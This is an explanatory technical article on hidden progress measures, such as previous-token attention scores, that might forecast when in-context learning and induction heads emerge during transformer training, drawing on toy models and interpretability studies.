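# Hidden progress measures that forecast the onset of in-context learning during training

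## What is a hidden progress measure, and which onset is it meant to forecast?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information in its current input to predict better, with no change to its weights. In transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, this ability often appears abruptly during training, after a plateau in which the loss, the usual measure of progress, hardly falls. A hidden progress measure is a quantity computed from the network that changes during such a plateau. If it changes early and reliably, someone watching a training run could use it to predict when in-context learning will appear.

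*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the safety reason for forecasting when a capability will appear. If a capability can appear after a small amount of extra training, testing a half-trained model reveals little about the finished one. In-context learning is a good test case because researchers know unusually well which parts of a small network produce it.

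### Loss, attention and checkpoints

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, millions or billions of numbers that start out random. At each step of training, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved them.

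The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The training loss is the average of this over many tokens. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats, and if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6 nats. Engineers usually save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and anyone with a checkpoint can later compute other quantities from it.

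A transformer processes its input through a stack of layers. At every position it keeps a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. At position i, a head divides a total attention of 1 among position i and the positions before it, then copies over a mixture of the information at those positions, weighted by the attention. A(i, j) is the attention that a given head at position i assigns to position j. Because the layers run in order, a head can use what heads in earlier layers have written.

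### The induction circuit

If a text contains the sequence A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens, a reader who had noticed the earlier pair would guess that B comes next. Transformers typically learn to make the same guess using two attention heads in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes this mechanism.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends to the token just before it and copies information about that token forward. The position of B now carries a record that its predecessor was A.
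2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A compares the current token with the records at all earlier positions. The record at B matches, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B into its output, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

The two heads together form the induction circuit, which needs more than one layer. A head computes its attention from the content of the current and candidate positions, but the position of B contains no information about what came before B unless a head in an earlier layer has put it there.

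This is why the previous-token head became the leading candidate for an early signal. The circuit needs this head, but the head can't continue a repeated sequence by itself, so it could form while in-context learning is still absent. However, the diagram doesn't show that it must form first, since both heads could develop together. It is also not the only possible component. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different route, in which the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their position, and the later head shifts that position forward by one.

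### Four scores

Researchers track the circuit through training by measuring each piece of it. Two of the measures describe a single head, and two describe the whole model's behaviour. The repeated-sequence tests use L random tokens written twice in a row.

- Previous-token score of a head = the average of A(i, i − 1) over all positions i from the second onwards.
- Prefix-matching score of a head = the average of A(i, i − L + 1) over all positions i in the second copy.
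- Copy advantage = the average loss on the first copy minus the average loss on the second copy.
- In-context learning score = the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts.

The prefix-matching score uses the attention from each token in the second copy to the position L − 1 places earlier, which holds the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A perfect induction head puts all its attention there and scores 1. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to their training data, uses essentially the same score and dates the start of a head's formation to the checkpoint where the score rises above a noise floor of about 0.1.

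Random tokens make the copy advantage a clean test because knowledge of English doesn't help predict them, so the model can improve on the second copy only by using the first. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the loss on the first copy cannot average less than about 11.1 nats, and a model that copied perfectly would avoid nearly all of that loss on the second.

The in-context learning score is measured on ordinary text, where the effect is much smaller and other factors also affect the score. It is negative when context helps, though people usually quote the size of the drop as a positive number. Olsson and colleagues say they chose positions 500 and 50 somewhat arbitrarily, and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. They do not use the more popular meaning of in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The two may not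 emerge together, so an early signal for one need not be a signal for the other.

The previous-token score describes its head almost completely, but the prefix-matching score leaves out part of what an induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported the evidence in a comment published with the 2022 paper. In two-layer transformers, his team replaced the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the preceding token, which recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. A simple idealised pattern for the induction head recovered only about 65%, plus another 10% once the pattern included matches on two preceding tokens.

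### The abrupt change of 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The small ones had one to six layers, and the largest had 13 billion weights. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning developed in a narrow window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before the window, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterward the gap was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in small and large models alike. With a gap of 0.4 nats, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

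Induction heads formed in the same window. In every model with more than one layer, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply from near zero. The one-layer models never formed induction heads and never gained much in-context learning. The predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing the repeated name "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice been followed by "Dursley".

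The plateau in these models is of a particular kind. Their total loss was falling steadily before the window, as they learned which tokens are common and which tend to follow which. What stayed nearly flat was the part of the improvement that comes from distant context. On the total loss curve the whole event shows up as a small bump, a short stretch where the loss falls faster than it did just before. (Small networks on artificial tasks have much starker plateaus, and the reasons for them are a subject of their own.)

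Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, and the paper has two better arguments. For the small models, the team removed attention heads one at a time and measured the damage; in those built from attention alone, almost all the in-context learning turned out to come from induction heads. They also changed the architecture. A head computes its attention by comparing a vector at the current position with a vector, called a key, at each candidate position. Their "smeared key" models blend each key with its predecessor's:

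new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The blend supplies directly what a previous-token head otherwise has to provide. With it, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they never develop otherwise, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. That is a strong hint that the previous-token step is part of what holds the ability back, at least in small networks.

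The study could not establish much about the order of the changes, however. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, one for about every 50 million tokens, but only 14 or 15 of each large one, at step counts that double each time. For most of the large models, one checkpoint fell at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore contains a single checkpoint, and two changes hundreds of millions of tokens apart would look simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues warn that co-occurrence at this resolution is weaker evidence. They also trained each model only once, and used the same text in the same order for all models on a given dataset. These runs therefore cannot show how much the timing varies with the seed, the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and data order.

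### Where "hidden progress" comes from

The idea of progress behind a flat loss took shape on sparse parities, a problem unrelated to language. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on this problem. The input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the values at k fixed positions, which the data doesn't identify. In one set-up, n is 50 and k is 3. Knowing only some of the positions doesn't help to predict the answer, because the product of the values at two right positions and one wrong one matches it only half the time. During training, the error stays near chance for a long time and then falls rapidly to zero.

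Barak and colleagues give good reasons to think that the network doesn't find the right set by blind search, although it looks that way from outside. Blind search would sometimes succeed in its first few steps, but no network did in a million trials. The time to success also depended heavily on the initial weights and much less on which random examples came afterwards, so it was partly determined before training began.

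To display the progress directly, they plotted the largest distance that any single weight had moved from its starting value:

ρ(t) = max over i of |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

The reason for this choice is that training pushes the weights on the relevant positions steadily in one direction, so their displacement grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps t. The irrelevant weights only jitter, so their displacement grows like the square root of t and is eventually outgrown by the steady movement. In the plots, ρ rises visibly faster than it would from jitter alone, while loss and accuracy show no visible progress.

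Barak and colleagues define a progress measure broadly, as any function of the training state that is predictive of the time left until the network succeeds, meaning only that the two are not statistically independent. They point out that trivial examples qualify. If a program tries every possible set of positions in a fixed order, its step counter is a progress measure. They used ρ to refute the explanation that the network learns by blind search. They did not use it to predict when a run would finish or try to describe how it evolves.

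Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, started instead by reverse-engineering a trained network. The task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and returning the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon answered those perfectly but failed on the rest until around epoch 10,000, when it fairly suddenly got nearly all of them right. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) This late, sudden generalisation is called grokking.

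Inside the trained network they found a neat algorithm. The network represents each number as an angle, adds by rotating around a circle, and does so at five particular frequencies. That gave them two measures, both of which involve deleting parts of the network's output and checking the loss again:

- Restricted loss = the loss when the output keeps only its constant part and the components at the five key frequencies that depend on the sum.
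- Excluded loss = the loss on the training data when the output loses only the components at the key frequencies.

Restricted loss measures how well the general algorithm performs on its own, while excluded loss measures how well the network could perform without it, by memorising. The network memorised until epoch 1,400. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary losses on both seen and unseen pairs stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was moving from memorised answers to the algorithm. The sudden improvement came between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as training removed what remained of the memorisation.

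These 8,000 epochs of hidden change could not have served as an early warning during training. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies by examining the finished network, and the measures cannot be computed at epoch 5,000 without them. They also acknowledge that, even with the measures, they knew of no critical value that would predict when the visible change would occur.

The induction circuit is more useful on both counts. Researchers already know the circuit from networks trained earlier, so they can compute the previous-token score on a new network from the first training step, without needing the finished model. They can test by experiment whether the score has a critical value.

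### Coincident, leading, forecasting

Nanda and colleagues reserve the term "hidden progress measure" for quantities that precede the abrupt change and are causally linked to it. The looser sense, a quantity that changes while the loss is nearly flat, is more useful here because it leaves open how the quantity relates to the abrupt change. Researchers often conflate three different claims that can be made when such a quantity changes.

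In the weakest case, the signal coincides with onset, which here means the training step or token count at which a stated measure of in-context learning first crosses a stated threshold. The prefix-matching scores of 2022 are coincident indicators because they rose in the same window as in-context learning. Such indicators can help explain a change, but they give no warning of it.

A leading indicator changes before onset. Researchers have nearly always identified such indicators in hindsight, from the checkpoints of a completed run, as they did with the restricted and excluded losses. This is a lenient test, because an analyst who already knows when onset occurred can try many signals and thresholds and keep the combination that happened to change early. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for early warning from network internals is retrospective, and that such signals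 need to be tested prospectively before anyone relies on them.

Forecasting requires fixing the signal, the threshold and the rule for turning an alarm into a predicted date before looking at new runs. A forecast can fail in ways that a retrospective finding cannot. The predicted date may be wrong, or the alarm may be false because the capability never appears in that run.

The lead, or amount of warning, is the step of onset minus the step of the alarm. Suppose a training run produces these invented readings.

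| Training step | Highest previous-token score | Copy advantage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.0 |
| 4,500 | 0.06 | 0.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 5,500 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 6,000 | 0.55 | 2.4 |

Suppose the alarm triggers when the previous-token score reaches 0.10, and onset is defined as a copy advantage of 2 nats. The alarm then triggers at step 5,000 and onset comes at step 6,000, a lead of 1,000 steps. Lowering the onset threshold to 0.5 nats moves onset to step 5,500 and halves the lead, although the network is the same. If the thresholds stay at their original values but only the checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 6,000 are available, the alarm and onset both appear at step 6,000. The measured lead is then zero, and the score wrongly appears to rise at the same time as onset instead of before it.

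Real models show both effects. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows public models with about a billion weights. In a Pythia model, the milestones for previous-token heads and induction both arrive at about 6 billion tokens, on a coarse grid of checkpoints. In an OLMo model, induction arrives at 23 billion tokens and the previous-token milestone at 117 billion. That milestone requires thirty previous-token heads, but a circuit needs only one, so an early signal is still possible. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, uses the single highest-scoring head in the early layers and finds that the previous-token signal precedes copying in OLMo models too.

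An observer must also be able to apply the onset threshold while the run is still going. This rules out "half of the final value", because the final value is unknown until the end. Howe at first defined onset as half of each run's maximum, but dropped that definition after a late outlier in one public model's checkpoints spoiled it.

Howe's main experiment shows why a measure's lead time should be reported separately from its correlation with onset. Across 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed, the timing of an alarm based on the previous-token score had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the timing of onset, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps before onset. An alarm based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen to give the best result, reached the same correlation but had a median lead of only 50 steps. Howe calls the loss rule "a nowcast, not a forecast" because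 it ranks the runs correctly by detecting the change as it happens.

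## Why can the loss stay flat while the circuit is forming?

The induction circuit's dependence on two heads may explain the plateau. When a correct output requires several parts at once, improving any one of them barely lowers the loss, so training strengthens each part only slowly. Once each part is strong enough that improving the others substantially lowers the loss, the loss falls suddenly. The simplest version of this account has only two parts and can be solved exactly, so it can be used to calculate how early a part's growth could reveal the coming drop.

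### Two parts that multiply

Let a and b be the strengths of two parts. The output is their product, ab, and the correct output is 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

If both parts start at 0.01, their product is 0.0001 and the loss is almost exactly ½. Raising *a* alone to 1 would bring the product to only 0.01 and lower the loss by 2%.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each number in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. For very small steps this gives

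da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The push on a is proportional to b, and the push on b is proportional to a, so while both are tiny neither gets much of a push. If they start equal they stay equal, and a single number u can stand for both:

du/dt = u(1 − u²)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this equation while studying networks whose layers only multiply and add. For a starting value u₀, the solution is

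u(t)² = 1 / (1 + (1/u₀² − 1) e^(−2t))

Starting from 0.01, it gives these values.

| t | u | log u | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | −4.61 | 0.4999 |
| 1.10 | 0.030 | −3.51 | 0.4991 |
| 2 | 0.074 | −2.61 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.197 | −1.62 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.479 | −0.74 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.829 | −0.19 | 0.049 |

By t ≈ 1.10, u has tripled, but the loss has fallen by less than 0.2%. By t = 3, u has grown almost twentyfold, and the loss has still fallen by less than 8%. The loss reaches half its starting value at t ≈ 4.16 and is nearly zero by t = 5.

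The slow start comes from a saddle point at a = b = 0. The slope of the loss is zero there in every direction, but the point is not a minimum, because raising both numbers together lowers the loss. Raising one and making the other negative increases it. Training that starts near such a point leaves it slowly. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports the same geometry on the plateau of a small trained network. The curvature of the loss was slightly negative in at least one direction, as at a saddle, and about 560 times as strong in the steepest upward-curving direction. Successive changes to the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions during the plateau but lined up closely at the transition. An internal signal moved before the loss did in that task too, on average about halfway to the transition.

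### What an observer could extrapolate

Dividing the equation for u by u gives the growth rate of its logarithm:

d(log u)/dt = 1 − u²

While u is small, this rate is almost exactly 1, so log u rises in a straight line throughout the plateau. In the table, it rises by about 1 per unit of time up to t = 3. Anyone who can measure u could therefore predict when the loss will fall by fitting a line to log u and extending it. The loss halves when u is about 0.54. A line through the readings at t = 0 and t = 1.10 reaches u = 0.54 at t = 3.99, which is 4% too early because growth slows as u approaches 1.

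A cruder method doesn't require a curve. It triggers an alarm when u reaches 0.03 and defines onset as the moment the loss has halved. The alarm comes at time 1.10 and onset at 4.16, a ratio of 0.26. If that ratio were the same in every run, multiplying the alarm time by 3.8 would give the onset time. The results below show how well this rule works when the training run changes, with times converted into steps.

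| Run | Alarm (step) | Onset (step) | Lead (steps) | Alarm ÷ onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u starts at 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | 1,099 | 4,165 | 3,066 | 0.26 |
| Same start, learning rate 0.0005 | 2,198 | 8,329 | 6,131 | 0.26 |
| u starts at 0.001, learning rate 0.001 | 3,402 | 6,467 | 3,065 | 0.53 |

Halving the learning rate makes every stage of training take twice as long, so the lead doubles but the ratio stays the same, as it would under any change that only rescales time. A smaller starting value hardly changes the lead, because the path from 0.03 onwards is the same, but the run takes longer to reach 0.03, so the ratio rises to 0.53. A prediction using the ratio from the original run would now put onset at about step 12,900, twice as late as it actually occurs. Extending the line of log u would still predict onset with an error of about 3%.

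This invariance is a property of the toy model. Changing the learning rate in a real network may not make it follow the same trajectory at a different speed, so the ratio of 0.84 that Howe measured in trained transformers must be judged on its own evidence.

Extrapolation also depends on how many parts the circuit has. With three equal parts, the loss becomes ½(1 − u³)² and the growth equation becomes du/dt = u²(1 − u³). Starting from 0.01, u takes until t ≈ 67 to triple, and the loss doesn't halve until t ≈ 99, compared with 4.16 for two parts. The logarithm of u no longer rises in a straight line, because its growth rate is now roughly u, which keeps increasing. An observer who assumed two parts and extended the average rise in log u up to the alarm would forecast onset near t = 255. With three parts, 1/u changes steadily, so extending that instead would give nearly the right answer.

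### Clamping the parts of a real circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, counted them by intervening while networks trained. Their transformers had two attention layers with eight heads each and no other processing layers. The task used Omniglot, a collection of images of handwritten characters. Each input contained two different characters, each followed by its label, and then a query character that matched one of them. The network had to output the matching label. The researchers paired characters with labels at random in every input, so memorising the pairs was useless and the network had to use the context. Most experiments used 50 characters and five labels.

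The network soon learned to answer with one of the two labels in the context, which gave an accuracy of 50% instead of the 20% expected from guessing among all five. The loss then plateaued at log 2, or 0.69 nats. When induction heads formed, the loss fell suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network also handled characters it had never seen in training, so it had learned a general method.

Singh and colleagues divided that method into five computations:

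1. A first-layer head at each label attends to the preceding token, which is the character the label belongs to.
2. The head copies information about that character into the label's position.
3. A second-layer head reads the right information from each position. It needs the query character, the records that the first layer has written, and the labels themselves.
4. It matches the query character to the record of the same character.
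5. It copies the attached label to the output.

The previous-token score measures only how much a head attends to the previous token. A head can score perfectly and still output information about that token in a form the second layer has not yet learned to use.

To find which computations delayed learning, the team used a technique they call clamping, in which they fixed a computation in its perfect, final form from the first step of training and let the rest of the network learn. If only one part is left to learn, the product model predicts that the loss will fall smoothly, with no plateau. In the two-part example, fixing a at 1 gives db/dt = 1 − b, and the loss halves at t ≈ 0.35 instead of 4.16.

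Before turning to the transformer, Singh and colleagues tried the idea on a toy model with three vectors, which are lists of numbers, in place of a and b:

L = ½ Σ (aᵢ* bⱼ* cₖ* − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

The stars mark the target values, and the sum runs over every combination of i, j and k. With nothing clamped, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. With c clamped, the plateau was shorter but the drop was still sudden. The loss fell smoothly from the start only with both b and c clamped. They proved that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle, and their argument suggests that each additional part makes the saddle harder to leave.

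In the real network, all eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree, and removing any single one lowered accuracy by at most about 1%. Each could also learn the task by itself, though more slowly than the eight together. Because of this redundancy, the team kept only the strongest second-layer head, so that they had one circuit to analyze, and obtained these loss curves.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
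|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the preceding token | Steps 2 to 5 | Similar plateau and drop |
| Whole first-layer computation | Steps 3 to 5 | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | First layer and matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching only | Nearly smooth |
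| Finding the right label | Copying only | Smooth |

The result for the previous-token attention pattern matters most for forecasting. Giving the model a perfect pattern from the first step barely changed the loss plateau or the drop. Giving several first-layer heads the same pattern also made little difference, but giving it to all eight slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

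This is consistent with the smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues, which made in-context learning appear earlier in two-layer models. Smeared keys replace everything the previous-token head does, so they resemble the clamp on the whole first-layer computation, which also sped up the change. When only the attention pattern is clamped, the head must still learn to copy something useful.

Singh and colleagues concluded from the curves that three interacting subcircuits produce the sudden drop: the first layer, the match and the copy. The copy was a surprise because researchers had generally assumed that sending a label to the output was easy, and had concentrated on how the network finds the right label.

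In an ordinary network, the record of the preceding character and the label are added together in one list of numbers, and the second layer has to separate them. The clamp delivered them separately, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge made the task a little easier. This may account for part of the reduction from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations, so the first-layer effect may be smaller than it appears.

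They fixed computations rather than weights because the speed of learning varied widely when they froze finished first-layer weights from other networks into a new one. Learning was much faster if the weights came from a network with the same starting values. Each network apparently stores the record in its own format, which the second layer then has to learn. Some of the wait is therefore for coordination between layers, which no score computed from one head's attention would show.

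### Which part is slowest depends on the data

The three subcircuits respond differently to the training data. Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters in one set of runs and the number of labels in another, and both changes delayed the drop in loss. They then clamped two subcircuits at a time to see which one had slowed down.

Adding more characters delayed the match but not the copy, which makes sense because telling many characters apart takes a more precise comparison. Adding more labels made the copy much harder to learn but did not slow the match. When the team clamped only the first layer and let the match and copy develop together, both changes in the data caused a delay, and the team could not tell the two causes apart.

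A forecaster who watches only one part of the circuit can miss a delay in another. Suppose someone calibrates an alarm on previous-token attention using runs with five labels, then applies it to a run with many more. If the first layer forms on its usual schedule but the copy lags, onset will come later than forecast. In the extreme case, clamping fixes the attention pattern so that the previous-token score is 1 at the first step, and an alarm set at 0.10 would sound immediately, before the entire plateau.

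Isolated subcircuits learn much faster than the full circuit, so Singh and colleagues propose training them separately to predict how a change in the data will shift the drop in loss, without waiting for a full run. They did not use this method to predict when the drop would occur.

It is less clear how far the account extends to larger models. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, removed one attention head at a time from the circuits behind seven capabilities in the public Pythia models. A median of 17% of the capability survived, compared with the 50–83% expected if a partly complete circuit provided part of the capability. Removing a random head from outside the circuit did no harm. However, the result follows partly from Dong's definition, which counts a head as part of a circuit only if removing it alone destroys the capability.

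The finding also concerns circuits that have already formed, and Dong explains their formation differently. In Dong's view, the last missing parts align together in a single chance event, and earlier progress on some of them does not accumulate. If that were right, u would not grow steadily before the event, so there would be no trend to extrapolate. The smooth curves that Singh and colleagues obtained for isolated subcircuits fit gradual growth better, at least in two-layer networks on this task.

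### Does a forecasting signal have to be a cause?

Singh and colleagues object to progress measures in general, because the way the measured quantity grows may or may not influence how everything else grows. They consider the evidence correlational even when a researcher intervenes on each saved checkpoint, because the intervention comes after the training that produced the checkpoint.

In their toy model, they measured how closely vector a pointed in the target direction during an ordinary run, and what loss each checkpoint would have if b and c were already correct. Both measures changed suddenly, just as the overall loss did. But vector a was learned smoothly when b and c were clamped throughout training, so the abruptness came from its interaction with the other vectors. The transformer gave a similar result. When they supplied each checkpoint of a normal run with a perfect match and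 recorded the loss, the copy appeared to develop early but abruptly. That measure alone would not have shown that the copy is a single, smoothly learned part.

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports similar evidence from a grokking experiment, which applied the restricted and excluded losses to a task about odd and even numbers. The restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary loss on unseen examples. The researchers also briefly changed the weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights, and recorded how far each change shifted the time of generalisation. The size of these shifts followed a regular pattern about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed run generalised, so disturbing the network revealed a structure that passive measurement had missed. The method does not provide a ready-made warning, though,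 because measuring the shifts requires training the disturbed copies until they generalise.

The objection is convincing as an argument about explanation. Forecasting requires less, because a signal that causes nothing can still be useful if it reliably comes first. The product model gives a reason to expect this. The gradient on a is proportional to b, so a can't grow much unless b is growing too, and measuring either one gives information about both. The growth of a can be forecast even though it looks abrupt on an ordinary plot, because it is steady from the beginning on a logarithmic scale. The forecast is limited by how soon the measurement can distinguish that growth from noise.

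The reasoning fails if a grows for some other reason. Howe built an artificial language in which knowing the preceding token helped with prediction even when there was nothing to copy. An alarm based on previous-token attention alone still went off in all ten runs where Howe prevented induction from forming.

Second-layer parts of the circuit can also form because another strategy uses them. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, a follow-up by the group behind the clamping study, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained similar networks on 12,800 classes of characters. The networks stalled on a long plateau when in-context learning was the only strategy that worked, but in-context learning appeared quite quickly when memorised labels could also help. This happened because both strategies can use the second layer. A new network learned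 from context rapidly when given the finished second layer and output weights of a network that had ended up relying on the partly memorised strategy. In such a case, both strategies shape the growth of the second layer, so its timing need not match that of in-context learning alone.

Progress measures have practical advantages, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They are easy to compute and require only saved checkpoints, whereas clamping requires training new networks and takes about three times as much computation per iteration. It therefore makes sense to combine the two methods. Clamping experiments on small networks can establish which parts a capability needs and which one is likely to be slowest, and a progress measure for that part can then be tracked in a larger run. The product model cannot predict which part will show growth first, because a and b are interchangeable in it.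 In attention models that researchers have solved mathematically, the parts have different roles and can grow in a definite order.

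## Which quantity do solvable attention models say grows first?

In the product model the two parts grow together, because each is useless without the other. Attention models differ because an untrained attention head spreads its attention almost evenly, so it passes on an average of everything in the context, which contains a little of the right answer. The weights that turn this average into a prediction can therefore start to improve before any head attends to the right place. In most of the attention models that researchers have solved, these output weights grow first, while previous-token attention, the leading candidate for an early signal, often grows last.

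### One attention pattern and one output

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied roughly the smallest model that shows the effect. The input is a sequence of T random vectors with d entries each, and the correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The network has to learn to attend only to the last position and to apply the transformation. Its simplified attention layer learns one score per position, which doesn't depend on the vector at that position.

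Under mild assumptions, two numbers describe the whole of training. One is w, the size of the output weights in the direction of the correct transformation. The other is s, the amount by which the last position's score exceeds the others. The attention on the last position is

attention = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−s))

Both numbers start at zero, so this attention starts at 1/T. Near the start, they obey

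dw/dt = (1 + s)/τ

ds/dt = w/τ

where τ = T√d. The 1 in the equation for w is the push that the output weights get from evenly spread attention. The equation for s has no such term, so attention can't move until w has moved. The solution is w = sinh(t/τ) and s = cosh(t/τ) − 1, which means that w at first grows in proportion to t, and s in proportion to t².

For T = 512 and d = 64, w ends at 8. At t = τ/2, roughly a third of the way through the plateau, w has reached about 0.5, or 6% of its final value, while the attention on the last position has risen only from 0.20% to 0.22%. Measuring w would therefore give a usable signal before any change was visible in the attention map. But measuring w requires knowing the correct transformation, which in a real network usually means having the finished weights.

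*Focus and Dilution* (2026) reports the same order for attention that starts from small random weights instead of zero. The weights outside the attention block quickly line up in a single direction, while the weights that determine attention stay close to their initial size because the gradient of the loss with respect to them is negligible near zero.

### The induction circuit in three numbers

To form an induction circuit, a network must learn two attention patterns and an output. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained small networks on a classification task that needs all three. Each input contained eight items, each with one of 32 possible labels, followed by a query item for the network to label. Some training sequences used entirely new items with random labels, so the network could get the answer only from the context. Each network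 had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier that produced the label.

Accuracy on new items crept up slowly and then jumped. To see what lay behind this, Reddy tracked four progress measures:

- Context-label accuracy = the probability that the network predicts some label present in the context.
- Attention to labels = the total attention from the query to all the labels, in the second layer.
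- Previous-token attention = the previous-token score of the first-layer head.
- Attention to the correct label = the attention from the query to the right label, in the second layer.

Context-label accuracy and attention to labels rose during the slow phase. The network was learning to pick one of the eight labels in its context, which raises accuracy from 1/32 towards 1/8. (The networks of Singh and colleagues settled on the same partial strategy during their plateau.) Previous-token attention and attention to the correct label appeared only at the jump. The curves were similar for all six seeds.

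Reddy then tested which early signals mattered. A reduced model with three adjustable numbers in place of the attention layers reproduced the jump. Removing the number that controlled attention to labels in general did not change the jump, so that signal merely accompanies the slow phase. Removing the slow phase itself had a large effect. This was done by including every possible label in each sequence, which made picking a label from the context no better than guessing. Only two of six seeds then found the in-context solution, and the other four reached a worse one. This intervention also changes the task, since it leaves fewer labels to choose from, but a formula for the loss independently supports the result.

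Let p be the strength of previous-token attention, m the strength of the second-layer match between the query and the right label, and o the strength of the output weights. With N pairs in the context and M possible labels, Reddy's loss is

Loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (M − N)e^(−z′))

z = o(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)

z′ = o e^y/(e^y + 2N)

y = m e^p/(e^p + N)

Here z measures how strongly the network favours the correct label over the others in the context, and z′ measures how strongly it favours the correct label over labels absent from the context. The three strengths are nested because p acts only through y, where m multiplies p, and y acts only through z and z′, where o multiplies y.

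If all three start at zero, only o has a gradient pushing it up, of size (M − N)/(M(2N + 1)). Once o is above zero, m starts to grow, and p starts to grow only when both o and m are above zero. Expanding the formulas near the start gives growth like t for o, t² for m and t⁴ for p. With eight pairs, 32 labels and a learning rate of 1, the values at t = 10 are about 0.44 for o, 0.013 for m and 0.00008 for p. Eventually o is large enough for m and p to rise rapidly, and the loss drops sharply. If M equals N, the initial gradient on o disappears and the starting point becomes a saddle, which is consistent with the four seeds that deviated.

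Reddy wrote this model by hand, guided by experiments. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived nearly the same three numbers from the training equations. Their network also labels a query item from N item-label pairs, using two attention layers and a linear output. It has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors that represent items and labels. They proved that 19 numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters, describe all these weights throughout training, whatever D is.

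The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that gradients are averaged over all possible data, and that the data distribution is unchanged by rotation. Rotating everything then leaves the average gradient unchanged, and any block of weights that no rotation changes must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Applying this argument to each block, with a slight variation for the position vectors, leaves 3 free parameters in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output.

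In trained networks, only three of the 19 ended up large, and they correspond to p, m and o. Muşat and colleagues trained those three alone, holding the other 16 at zero. The loss curve was very similar, though the drop came slightly sooner. This suggests that the induction circuit in this network forms on its own, which may not be true of real networks.

In the three-number version, o provably always passes ½ first, then m, then p. The time o takes is proportional to N for long contexts, and the times for m and p are proportional to N². The proof assumes orthogonal inputs and a query that always repeats the last item in the list, although the network cannot exploit that fixed position.

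With untrained attention, the correct label makes up about 1/N of the average that reaches the output, so the gradient on o is proportional to 1/N. The match, m, grows next because untrained first-layer attention already carries a faint trace of the preceding item. Each label attends evenly to everything up to its own position, and later labels spread their attention over more tokens, so an item leaves its strongest trace at its own label. That trace is about 1/N as strong as a trained previous-token head would make it. The second layer can learn from it, but the gradient on m is only about 1/N². The gradient on p becomes strong only once o and m are both in place, and p then rises quickly.

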